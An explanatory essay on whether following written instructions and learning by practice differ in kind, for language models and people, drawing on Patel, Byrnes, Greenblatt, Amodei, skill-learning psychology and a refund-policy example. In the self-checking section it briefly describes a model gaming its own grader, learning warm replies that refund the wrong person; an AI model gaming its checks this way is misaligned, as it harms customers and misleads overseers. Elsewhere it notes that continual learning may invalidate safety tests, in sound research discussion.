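# Following written instructions and learning by practice in language models and people

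## The contrast between following instructions and learning by practice

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text in reply to text. Companies now give such models work that they used to give to trained staff. A person usually gets good at a job by doing it many times and finding out what went wrong, whereas a model usually gets a written description of the job and has to do it well at the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether these are different kinds of learning or differ only in degree. The answer matters for tests that compare how few examples people and models need, or how well they cope with new cases, because such comparisons depend on what counts as learning.

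### Refund requests under a written policy

One example is an online shop that handles refund requests under a 40-page policy. Much of such a policy is procedure. The retail policy in *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025), a test for customer-service models, requires whoever answers the customer to first establish the customer's identity by email address or by name and zip code. They must refuse any request that concerns another customer, and before they change an order they must list the details and get an explicit yes. Suppose a man wants a refund for a dented kettle and has a photograph of the dent, but the order is on his wife's account.

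A new employee has read the policy once and remembers some of it. In her first week she keeps the document open, takes ten minutes to find the page on damaged goods, and may well refund a kettle without noticing that it was bought on someone else's account, until her manager points it out. By the third month she has met the same problem a dozen times, with flatmates, parents and office managers, and checks the name on the account first. By the sixth month she opens the policy only for rare cases.

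*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found a similar learning curve in a related job. It studied 5,179 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large software firm. Chats lasted 40 minutes on average, and managers gave each worker feedback once a week. New workers resolved about 1.8 chats an hour. Those who never had help from an AI system reached about 2.5 after eight to ten months, a gain of nearly 40 per cent. Most people would expect this gradual improvement, though some of it may reflect who stayed in the job, since contact centres lose an estimated 60 per cent of their staff each year.

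A model in the same job is given all forty pages along with the man's message and must produce the right reply. The relevant measure is *first-attempt performance*, meaning how well it does the task without having attempted it before. (People in this debate often say "one-shot", which elsewhere means a prompt that contains one worked example.) The model can refuse the refund and explain why on its first case, but if it gets the account rule wrong there, it is liable to get it wrong again on its five-thousandth, because nothing carries over from the first conversation unless somebody changes the text or retrains the model.

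*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the usual failures in a simulated version of this work: wrong information, breaches of policy, unfinished transactions and misread intentions. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, by Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), customer-service systems written by experts passed 82.2 per cent of their conversations with simulated customers. Each customer has a hidden goal, and a conversation passes only if the company's database ends in the correct state and the customer has received the correct information. The pass rate reflects the experts' design as well as the model's ability, but it suggests a level of performance that would be high for a new employee's first day and is too low for unsupervised work.

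### How a model gets its abilities

A model's abilities are stored in its *weights*, billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network acts on the next. Developers set the weights in stages, starting with *pretraining*. They run an enormous amount of text through the network, which predicts the next word at each point. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next word and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After weeks or months of this on tens of thousands of chips or more, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. By then its weights hold grammar, facts and a good deal about how refund policies and polite refusals usually go.

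Developers then *fine-tune* the model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of data. The shop could fine-tune a model on ten thousand old chats that its best staff handled well. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For refunds, the score might depend on whether the model returned the right sum to the right card. Reinforcement learning is a form of *practice*, which here means repeated attempts at a task, with feedback, that change how the learner does it later. A model on its first day at the shop may therefore have had a lot of practice with programming, mathematics and perhaps simulated customers, but none with this shop's policy.

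Once the model is in use, its weights stay fixed, but its *context* changes. The context is the text the model has before it while it works: the policy, the customer's messages, any notes, and the model's own earlier output. The software around the model, its *harness*, controls what goes into the context and which actions the model can take, such as looking up an order. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that praise for a good answer doesn't change the weights, and the memory features of commercial chatbots amount to notes in a separate database. Companies have reasons to keep the weights fixed. New training tends to overwrite old abilities, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*, and a model that learned from every chat would also learn from customers who wanted to corrupt it.

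An ordinary commercial model's weights stay fixed while a shop uses it, but this is a convention, and researchers have begun to break it. Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, to its own graded answers and to the means of running itself. The model found an internal pattern that distinguished the mathematics answers it finished from those that reached the length limit first, and it weakened that pattern in its weights. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model then scored 6.6 points higher on 490 new problems. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a commentary on Fan and colleagues' paper, Downes (2026) thinks the work could one day count as a major turning point.

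### Knowledge, context and weights

Philosophers and psychologists distinguish *declarative knowledge*, which a person can put into sentences ("refunds go only to the account holder"), from *procedural knowledge*, which a person uses in doing a task but may be unable to describe. The shop's policy consists of *declarative instructions*, text that states facts, rules or procedures without showing anyone performing the task. The employee's habit of looking at the name first is procedural. Psychologists call the change from declarative to procedural knowledge *proceduralisation*. Through practice, the employee stops recalling the rule before she acts.

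Types of learning also differ in whether they change a network's weights. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) describes *in-context learning* as the ability to pick up a new task from examples or instructions in the context, through the network's activity alone. In *in-weight learning*, the usual kind, errors change the weights. Given "strawberry: red" and "banana: yellow", a language model will often complete "plum" with a colour without any change to its weights.

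Instructions and practice can each work through either a model's context or its weights. The shop could therefore choose any of four arrangements, including the less obvious ones of instructions in the weights and practice in the context.

| | Change in the context | Change in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| From written instructions | The harness puts the policy before the model in every chat | The shop trains the model on the text of the policy, then leaves the policy out |
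| From attempts with feedback | The model's failed tries and the corrections stay in view for the rest of the chat | The shop runs reinforcement learning on thousands of simulated refund chats |

Arguments about instructions and practice often compare the top left of this table with the bottom right, and so change two things at once.

Two measures come up throughout the debate. *Sample efficiency* is how few examples, attempts or actions a learner needs to reach a given level. On the account rule, a model that applies the policy correctly needs no attempts, while the employee needed at least one mistake. *Generalisation* is a learner's success on cases that differ from those it learned from. For example, a customer might ask for a refund on a gift card from a shop that has since merged with this one. The policy does not cover this request, and six months of chats may not have included one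 like it, so both the employee and the model must extend what they already know to a new case.

### Four meanings of "different in kind"

The claim that instruction and practice differ in kind can mean any of four things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The claim that the two differ may be about mechanism. In a model, text in the context changes the network's activity, while training changes its weights, and anyone with access can confirm this by comparing the weights before and after. For people the evidence is indirect, since nobody can freeze the connections in a brain and see which abilities remain. Some of it comes from patients with amnesia, who have learned to read mirror-reversed words quickly while remaining very poor at recognising the words they had read. This suggests that skill and factual memory depend on partly separate systems. The case for two mechanisms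 in people would be much weaker if brain damage always impaired both together.

The claim may instead be about content, meaning that some part of a skill cannot be put into words. To test this, the shop could have its best employee write down everything she knows, give the text to a capable newcomer, and look for a gap that only practice closes. But it is hard to tell knowledge that nobody can write down from knowledge that nobody has written down yet. Shi and colleagues studied the second kind. They split each company's policy into single checkable facts, each of which fits in a sentence. In some tasks, they removed some of these facts from the documents and gave them to a simulated client, who revealed them only when questioned. AI systems that had to build a customer-service system from such materials scored at most 23.9 per cent, compared with 82.2 for experts, partly because they asked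 the client almost nothing. This was a failure to find the instructions, so it is not evidence about whether instructions are enough.

The support workers are a closer example of knowledge that is hard to write down. Their AI assistant had learned from transcripts of successful and unsuccessful chats, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it captured habits of the best workers that managers had struggled to explain. If they are right, the assistant still passed those habits on in writing, but as suggested replies rather than rules.

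Two ways of learning differ in behavioural profile if an observer could tell them apart from outside, by the shape of the learning curve, what transfers to new cases and the typical errors. Russin and colleagues looked for such a difference in networks that sorted items into two categories. The items varied on two features, comparable to the length and angle of a line, with eight values each. In one version, a single feature decided the category, so a short rule covered every item. In the other, the boundary ran diagonally across both features, and no short rule worked. Each network received 32 of the 64 items, either one category at a time or in shuffled order.

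A network that could learn only through its weights did better with shuffled items in both versions, because when the categories came in blocks, training on the second wiped out what it had learned about the first. Another network, which earlier training had equipped to learn from context, handled the short-rule version with its weights fixed and did better with blocks, but it struggled with the diagonal boundary. People do better with blocks on the short-rule version and with shuffled items on the diagonal one. The mechanism and the profile are therefore linked, but only loosely, since the second network's advantage with blocks came from the blocked examples in its earlier training, and different training might have produced a different result. For refunds, the useful comparison would be between the mistakes of a model given the policy and those of an employee with six months' experience.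 If both go wrong on the same cases, their profiles are more alike than the ways they learned.

Durability, whether the gain lasts, is the easiest of the four to test, because it only requires taking the text away. Without the policy in its context, the model can only guess the account rule from what it learned about shops in general during pretraining, while the employee can carry on without the document. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the phrase "learning curve" for workers with the AI assistant because faster work might mean only that they were following its suggestions. They used the assistant's outages to check. When it failed a month after workers had started using it, they handled chats little faster than before it arrived. When it failed after three months, they were faster than before, even without its help. The gain appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely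 from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, conclude that the AI assistant helped workers learn and retain answers. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimates are noisy and the assistant's outages were rare and not necessarily random. The study also can't show that what people learn from reading alone lasts, since these workers had tried the suggestions on real customers and seen the reactions.

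### Three positions

In models, following instructions and learning by practice are known to work by different mechanisms, so the debate is mostly about whether they also differ in what is learned, how the learner behaves and how long the learning lasts. Some hold that practice teaches things that instructions cannot, and that a model with fixed weights therefore lacks part of what an experienced worker has. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares the model's situation to learning the saxophone from written notes, calls the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", as Transformer reports. Others think the difference is one of degree, and that larger models with more and better context will close it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects continued scaling to yield something indistinguishable from the human way of learning. A third view is that people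 and models both learn in both ways, since people often do well from instructions alone and models owe much of their skill to practice in training. On this view, researchers should compare the two ways of learning within people and within models, instead of comparing people with models.

Experiments could test some of the disagreements between these positions. A learner may state the account rule and still refund the kettle. Researchers call this failure the *knowing-doing gap*, and the extent to which closing it requires practice is disputed. It is also unclear whether training on examples carries over to new cases as well as reading does, and whether an experienced worker's notes can contain enough for the next worker, or the next copy of a model, to start where she left off. People also disagree about whether to compare the employee's six months with the model's first reply or with the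 whole of its training.

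## The case that practice teaches what instructions cannot

By June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and draft essays with him. He rated them five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve, while his human editors had become very good. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) attributed this difference to how people learn. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, would be a system able to do nearly all the mental work that people do.) He concluded that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and collect small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence.

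### The saxophone argument

In the essay, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel compares two ways of teaching a child the saxophone. Normally, the child blows into it, listens to the sound and adjusts. In the alternative, each student gets one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker on an instrument she has never held. She fails too, so the teacher improves the notes for another beginner. Patel thinks no notes, however refined, would teach someone to play. Yet users teach a model this way, since they can improve only the text.

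One reply is that reinforcement learning already gives models practice. Patel answers that engineers have to build a special training environment for each skill, whereas his editors improved by noticing things themselves and thinking about what the audience liked. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sees this gap as only quantitative. Another reply is that models do learn within a session, and Patel agrees. After he had rejected a model's drafts for four paragraphs and shown it his own version, its suggestions for the next paragraph became good. But the improvement disappeared when the session ended, and summaries saved only part of it. The programming tool Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the reason for it was missing from the summary. Patel expects such summaries to be brittle outside software engineering, which he calls "very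 text-based".

The relay of students could fail for two reasons. The notes might leave out something a player can only feel or hear, in which case no text would be enough. Or the notes might be complete, but a beginner might still need hours of repetition to learn the breathing and finger movements they describe. In that case, the same notes could work for a professional clarinettist, who already has the underlying skills. A model that has been through pretraining and reinforcement learning may be more like the professional than the beginner.

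### Patel's position since 2025

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel used an example from a laboratory instead of music. At a dinner, a biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that his field could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, her next small task will be just as specific to that laboratory, and building a training pipeline for each task would not be worthwhile. He argued that workers are valuable because they learn such things from a few remarks or from their own attempts. He expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

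By June 2026 Patel had a more technical objection to notes. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he considers the proposal to fit an employee's first six months into a very long context. A model stores its context as intermediate results in a *KV cache*. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, this cache grows by 320 kilobytes with every *token*, a word or piece of a word. The model's weights store about 0.075 bits per token of training text. The context therefore takes up about 35 million times as much storage per token. This may help explain why models learn from context so efficiently, but it also makes context a poor place to keep years of experience. Patel adds that compression helps a learner generalise, because it keeps the broad pattern and drops most of the particulars.

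He therefore wants the learning to go back into the weights. He describes one method, *on-policy self-distillation*, in which a model with a long session in its context acts as the teacher, and training pushes the same model, without that context, to make the same predictions. He imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work beside someone for a week, get a thumbs up and absorb what it learned. A year earlier, he had given even odds that models would learn on the job as well as people by 2032. He has become more hopeful about models since then, but he repeats the saxophone comparison and still doubts that anyone can build up new skills by passing notes to themselves.

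In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He thinks models will soon be good enough at AI research to speed up the remaining discoveries. But he has kept his diagnosis of current models. In November, he said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". He thinks current models lack something that he expects machines to acquire.

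Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel's diagnosis on the podcast, as Transformer reports, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that continual learning might prove easier than it seems. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has cofounded a company to build systems that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and his cofounder Khurram Javed, summarises their "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is so much more complex than any learner or simulator that a learner has to keep updating its approximations. This gives a reason for constant practice that doesn't depend on physical skill. But people can update documents too, so the hypothesis counts against written instructions only if the changes are too many, or too local, for anyone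 to write down in time.

### Byrnes on imitating a learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks pretraining would not give a language model the ability to learn, even though much of the human-written text it is trained to continue records people getting better at things. He argues that a model can copy what a learner does without acquiring the *update rule*, the procedure that changes the learner after each attempt.

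His example is the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. For each possible move, the network estimates how many points will follow. After the move, the update rule compares that estimate with what happened:

error = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of move a in situation s, r is the number of points the move scored, and s′ is the new situation. max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best move available there, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later points count for less. Suppose the estimate was 5, the move scored 1 point, and the best next move has an estimate of 6. With γ = 0.9, the error is 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4, so the rule shifts the weights to raise the old estimate. Over about a million steps, the network goes from random moves to skilled play without examples of skilled play to learn from.

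Suppose engineers train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each move in the complete record of this improvement. They then freeze its weights and let it play. It may play much like the system that produced the record, but Byrnes does not expect it to keep improving over the next ten million moves until it plays in ways that never appeared there.

To do that, the frozen transformer would have to reproduce, in the temporary activity of its units, the effects of millions of updates to the teacher's weights. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search all possible programs, find that the teacher's learning program fits the record, and run it. But training a transformer searches only among transformers, and Byrnes thinks none of a practical size could hold another network's whole course of learning. The only practical way to find out what millions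 of updates produce is to carry them out, and a system that does this is learning rather than imitating. He grants that a model can imitate a few updates within its context. It might therefore write like a man called Joe today, or like Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory (a branch of mathematics), but it could not reproduce the years of learning in which Joe develops a field that nobody has yet described.

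Laskin and colleagues (2022) tried something close to this, called *algorithm distillation*. They trained transformers on the histories of other programs that were improving at simple tasks, and the transformers then improved at new versions of the tasks with their weights fixed. Byrnes is not persuaded. He compares the transformer to someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding a video-game opponent's weak point, then beats the opponent in five minutes without having learned how to find weak points. A better test would cut off the training history before the original program reached its best and see whether the transformer improved beyond that point.

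The main objection to Byrnes is that a language model can write notes to itself. The number of layers in the model limits how many successive steps it can complete before it produces a word. But each word becomes part of the context, so the model can work out an idea, explain it in a note and build on the note. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for writing notes it can use well.

Byrnes answers with another thought experiment. Engineers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text, and then put a linear algebra textbook in its context. Almost every sentence in the book connects one unfamiliar idea, such as a matrix, to another, such as a row operation. The model has to make sense of this in one pass through its layers before it can write the first word of a useful note. Its weights are the same when it writes the second word, so the book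 is no easier to understand, and its own notes are as hard to understand as the book. A human student would also be lost at first, but after some weeks her brain would have changed and she could understand the book. Byrnes thinks that if she could send her finished notes back to herself on the first day, they would not save her much of that time.

Nobody has run this experiment, and his answer depends on the point in dispute, which is whether any explanation could be simple enough for a model to use in one pass. The argument also applies mainly to learners who must form new concepts, and the shop's refund policy contains none that a model lacks. Byrnes himself says that a model trained on billions of lines of code could recombine what it already has, without learning anything, to do programming tasks that take a person eight hours. The mathematics of 2026 fits this distinction between recombining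 old concepts and forming new ones. As Patel recounts, an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, while the philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that such systems can find profound new fields.

### What practice changes in people

Psychologist Paul Fitts's *Perceptual-Motor Skill Learning* (1964) describes three stages of learning a skill through practice. In the cognitive stage, learners work out what to do, often by talking themselves through it. In the associative stage, they link the steps together and make fewer mistakes. By the autonomous stage, they act quickly, with little attention, and may be able to hold a conversation at the same time.

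John Anderson proposed a mechanism for this in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), as part of his ACT theory. A beginner stores an instruction as a fact and uses general-purpose procedures to interpret it. The new employee at the shop recalls that refunds go only to the account holder, finds the name on the account and compares it with the customer's. Each step takes time and uses *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Proceduralisation builds the fact into a new if-then rule, which Anderson calls a *production*, such as "if the customer's name differs from the name on the account, refuse the refund". *Composition* merges productions that regularly follow one another into one. Further practice strengthens the productions that work and narrows those that apply in the wrong situations.

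This theory applies to mental skills as well as movement. Anderson used it to explain how students learn to write geometry proofs, and Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, extends it to the control of attention and emotion. It also predicts that knowledge becomes narrower with practice, because a production runs only from its condition to its action, whereas a fact can be used for any purpose. In *Acquisition of Procedural Skills from Examples* (1994), Anderson and Fincham taught people rules that they could use in either direction. With practice, people became faster in the direction they had practised than in the reverse.

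In the debate about models, ACT theory better supports the claim that practice and instructions work through different mechanisms than the claim that they teach different content. The employee's new production adds little to the policy. It mostly saves her the time and effort of recalling and interpreting the written text. A model with the policy in its context may need this saving less, because it does not have to retrieve the text from a fallible memory, though it has other difficulties with long documents.

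Practice also has a typical learning curve. Newell and Rosenbloom, in *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice* (1981), gathered results on tasks as different as reading inverted text and checking geometry proofs. The time per attempt fell roughly according to a power law:

T = a · N^(−b)

T is the time that attempt number N takes, a is the time for the first attempt, and b sets how quickly the time falls. With a = 10 seconds and b = 0.4, the tenth attempt takes about 4 seconds and the hundredth about 1.6. Each tenfold increase in practice cuts the time by about 60 per cent, so the nine attempts after the first save about 6 seconds and the next ninety save only about 2.4.

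Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000) that this curve comes from averaging. They examined 7,910 series of attempts by 475 people, and in every set of unaveraged data an exponential curve fitted better. On an exponential curve, each attempt removes the same fraction of the time the learner can still save. Suppose two trainees start at ten seconds, and with each further attempt one halves her time while the other cuts his by 5 per cent. Their average time falls by 27.5 per cent at the first of these attempts but by only about 5 per cent at the eleventh. Learning appears to slow down in the average, although neither trainee's rate of improvement has changed.

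Neither curve shows what the learner has gained. In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988), Gordon Logan derived a power law by assuming a learner who only remembers more and more past cases and acts on whichever comes to mind first. Someone could in principle write those cases down.

The amnesic patients who learned mirror reading provide better evidence that skill is separate from memory for cases. In Cohen and Squire's *Preserved Learning and Retention of Pattern-Analyzing Skill in Amnesia* (1980), they practised on groups of words on three days and came back about three months later. They sped up at the same rate as healthy people and kept their speed, even though some could not remember having done the task. Healthy readers gained an extra advantage on repeated word groups because they could remember them. Martone and colleagues (1984) found the opposite pattern in Huntington's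 disease, a disorder that damages structures deep in the brain. Patients learned the skill slowly but recognised the words comparatively well.

A language model with notes is closer to the opposite of an amnesic patient, although people sometimes compare language models to such patients. The patients could not report the practice that had changed them, while the model has a full report of earlier sessions that left its weights unchanged. The experiment does not show whether good notes could have given a reader the same skill, because none of the groups learned from notes.

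Mazzoni and Krakauer came closer to comparing instruction with practice in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (2006). Participants moved a cursor from the centre of a ring of targets to one of them. The experimenters then rotated the cursor's path 45 degrees anticlockwise from the path of the hand. After participants missed twice, the experimenters explained the rotation and told them to aim at the neighbouring target, 45 degrees clockwise. The errors disappeared at once. But as participants continued, the cursor drifted clockwise past the correct target, although they were trying to hit it and could see themselves missing.

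This probably happened because unconscious adaptation corrects the gap between where people aim and where the cursor goes, whether or not the cursor hits the target, so it kept correcting for a rotation that the instruction had already dealt with. With longer training, people in Taylor and Ivry's *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* (2011) eventually changed their aim to cancel the drift. Instruction and practice clearly have separate effects in this task, since they pushed the hand in conflicting ways. But the instruction produced good performance at the first attempt, and practice made it worse for a while.

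### Tacit knowledge

The best-known phrase for this position comes from the philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out one face from a thousand without being able to explain how. Polanyi called such knowledge *tacit*.

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he had used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve that she needs for a given tilt depends on the inverse square of her speed. At half the speed she must therefore turn four times as sharply. Most cyclists cannot state this rule, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off. Faces are hard to describe, whereas physicists have described cycling and the description does not help the rider. (The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued more generally that applying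 a rule cannot always consist in consulting another rule.)

Some knowledge that looks tacit is merely unwritten. Poultry farmers want to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch, and experts were thought to need years of practice to learn how. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar asked an expert where to look and what shape to look for. Novices who were shown 18 photographs, many of them difficult, did little better than chance. After reading a short instruction about the shape, they did about as well as a sample of experts. Years of practice had still made the experts fast enough to sort about a thousand live chicks an hour. The biologist's macrophages may be a similar case.

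### Whether the argument carries over to office work

Playing the saxophone and riding a bicycle are physical skills. A saxophonist has to match her breath to her own lips, and no one writing instructions can know in advance exactly how she should do it. Much office work requires no such physical adjustment. A refund request, the refund policy, and the reply are all text. Some of what practice gives a human worker, such as faster recall and typing, is of little use to a model.

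Patel could answer that his own tasks also take in and produce language, and that the models still did not improve at them. But his examples point to a loss of written information. When a model's weights are fixed, its behaviour depends only on its context, apart from some randomness in the choice of words. Whatever his model gained by the fifth paragraph must therefore have come from the text of the session, including the paragraph he had rewritten. A new session with the same text would start with the same gain. Similarly, a sentence giving the reason might have saved the forgotten optimisation in Claude Code. These problems with durability and summaries do not show that text cannot hold the knowledge, although examples, like the suggested replies that helped the support workers, may convey it better than rules do.

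Patel has since narrowed his claim about office work. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he accepts that developers can train models on the tasks that software engineers, analysts and accountants have in common. Training may be very inefficient, but the developer pays for it once and uses the result in billions of sessions. He thinks many jobs also involve daily problems very unlike anything in the training data, and that the number of such problems varies by job.

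His argument is strongest for those local problems, particularly when the worker has to act to discover what matters. An editor learns which jokes Patel always cuts by trying cuts herself and seeing how he reacts. No one could have written that down on her first day, and it may take her months to find out. This shows that somebody has to practise. It would show that everybody does only if a capable newcomer, given the full record of her cuts and his reactions, still edited worse than she does.

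## The case that the difference is one of degree

Ryan Greenblatt accepts much of Patel's 2025 essay in a reply posted under it on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He agrees that learning on the job is very useful, and he too doubts that companies could automate most office work without further progress in AI. But he thinks Patel is wrong to treat reinforcement learning as unlike how an editor improves. His best guess is that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, and that the brain then makes an adjustment much like an update to a model's weights. In the refund job, the signal may come from the manager who points out the wrong account or from the employee's own judgment of the result. A developer could train a model on both kinds of signal.

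### Self-checking and sample efficiency

Greenblatt thinks such training currently works worse for a model than for a person because models lag in two respects. One is how reliably the learner can tell whether it has done well. This judgement has to stay accurate even as training favours replies that exploit its errors. Suppose a model grades its own refund replies and gives slightly too much credit for a warm tone. Each update makes warm replies more likely, and after thousands of updates the model may write warm replies that send money to the wrong person.

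The other quantity is sample efficiency, here meaning how much the learner gains from each update. An employee who refunds the wrong kettle may learn enough from that one mistake, because she can work out that the problem was the name on the account and not her greeting. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the whole chat a single score, so it takes many chats to determine which part of the reply led to it. Sample efficiency matters most when feedback is scarce, as with rare requests.

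He calls these issues "more like quantitative than qualitative" and notes that models are improving at both. But the gap in sample efficiency is very large. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* estimates that models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training, though the figure depends on what counts as a sample. A gap of that size can matter as much in practice as a difference in kind, because no shop will see a million disputes over gift cards. Greenblatt expects developers to work around the gap before they close it. They can build many practice environments, use a lot of computation where feedback is scarce, and train a skill once for every copy of the model. He guesses that AI will fully automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people.

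He uses a rough calculation to show how much he thinks is missing. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. In 2025 he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If a model could learn as efficiently as the best people while using no more computation than a brain, runs of that size would make it vastly superhuman almost at once.

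Greenblatt also points out that people often count quick learning on the job as part of intelligence. He separates ability over short periods, as in an IQ test, from ability over long periods with feedback. The two go together in people, but models are relatively weak at the second. This is a problem for a strict version of the view, which places people and models on a single scale. On such a scale, a model far ahead of most people on the first ability should not be far behind them on the second, so the comparison seems to need at least two scales.

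### Longer and better contexts

Nathan Lambert puts less weight on training. In August 2025 he argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that what Patel wants is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He doesn't expect models to learn as people do, and compares them to aeroplanes, which engineers developed from the Wright brothers' design to the Boeing 737 without trying to build a bird. He expects stronger models, with the right records in their context, to produce results that look the same. He is therefore making a claim about observable behaviour and doesn't dispute the difference in mechanism.

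Lambert thinks users have hardly tried this. Most of them ask a model for one answer at a time, and he knew of nobody who had put all the relevant material from their job into a form that a model could easily read. He had never tried giving a model everything he had published in the newsletter, though some models could already hold that much text, about 500,000 tokens by GPT-5 Pro's estimate. He thinks a model could easily give him useful advice on formatting new posts if someone labelled every existing one by topic and by how well it had done. He forecast better context management in 2026 and in-context learning "that feels like rapid adaptation" in 2027.

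Dario Amodei had made a similar case for longer contexts a few weeks earlier on Big Technology Podcast (2025). He said that nothing in machine learning prevents a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. The difficulty is in running such a model. He recalled that reasoning had also looked like a fundamental obstacle two years before, until reinforcement learning overcame it. He added that ten million Nobel-level biologists who could never absorb a new textbook would still make many breakthroughs. That argument concerns how valuable models are, not whether they learn as people do.

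In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 conversation with Patel, Amodei places people and models on one spectrum, which runs from evolution, through long-term and short-term learning, to immediate reaction. He puts pretraining between evolution and a person's own learning, because a brain starts with a good deal of inherited structure and a network starts with random numbers. He puts in-context learning between long-term and short-term learning, and says it resembles human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He adds that a million words, which a model can read in context, would take him days or weeks to read.

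Amodei's main example is programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as an external memory. Amodei answered that this concedes the point, since the context then holds everything the engineer would have had to learn on the job. They still disagreed about how much of what other jobs require a model could find in writing. For the job of Patel's video editor, Amodei imagined a model that studies the earlier interviews, the edit history and the audience's online reactions, and asks Patel and his staff questions. He gave roughly even odds that AI could do this within one to three years.

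Patel also raised the drop in quality that users report when contexts get very long. Amodei said this can happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then sells it for use with long ones, and he called it an engineering problem. At 30,000 tokens a day, 500 days of text-based work would fit into 15 million tokens, which is a large but imaginable context. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so the same context would hold only fifteen hours of footage. A context that might hold a refund clerk's experience would therefore be too short for a video editor's, unless someone first turned most of that experience into words.

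Amodei saw a good chance that a model that learns on the job would arrive within a year or two. But in another interview that month, with Ross Douthat, he doubted that AI would need this ability and suggested that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI safe. If millions of copies share fixed weights, they are at least all the same model. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi has made the related point that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid once a model keeps learning after release. Companies may therefore have some reason to hold back a method for learning on the job even if it works.

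### Notes and frequent retraining

*Prosaic continual learning* is the version of this plan that needs no theoretical breakthrough. After each task, the model writes short memories that stay in its context permanently, such as the company's preference for German or the location of a folder. It also writes longer documents about what it did and learned, which it searches when it needs to. In February 2026 Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, described something close to this. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it would look through his earlier projects, find, for instance, that a data set had needed a preparation step that wasn't obvious, and plan for it. He struggled to see why this was not a form of learning on the job.

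Suppose a model has a context of one million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories about each, it fills the other half in 50 days. By then its developer may have released a better model, which inherits and condenses the memories. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days.

The plan's weak point is writing the notes, because the model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack. Supporters grant that models have been poor at this, but they think developers could train the skill directly. One copy would finish a task and write notes, fresh copies would use the notes on similar and dissimilar tasks, and the first copy's reward would depend on how well the others did, minus a penalty for the length of the notes. On this view, people have to change their brains to learn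 because they can hold only about ten things in mind at once, and someone whose working memory never filled up would have less need to do so.

Retraining can also become more frequent. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a company that fine-tunes its model every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real work. If the interval shrank to an hour, it would be hard to say how the model differed from an employee who remembers the day's events at once and changes her habits more slowly.

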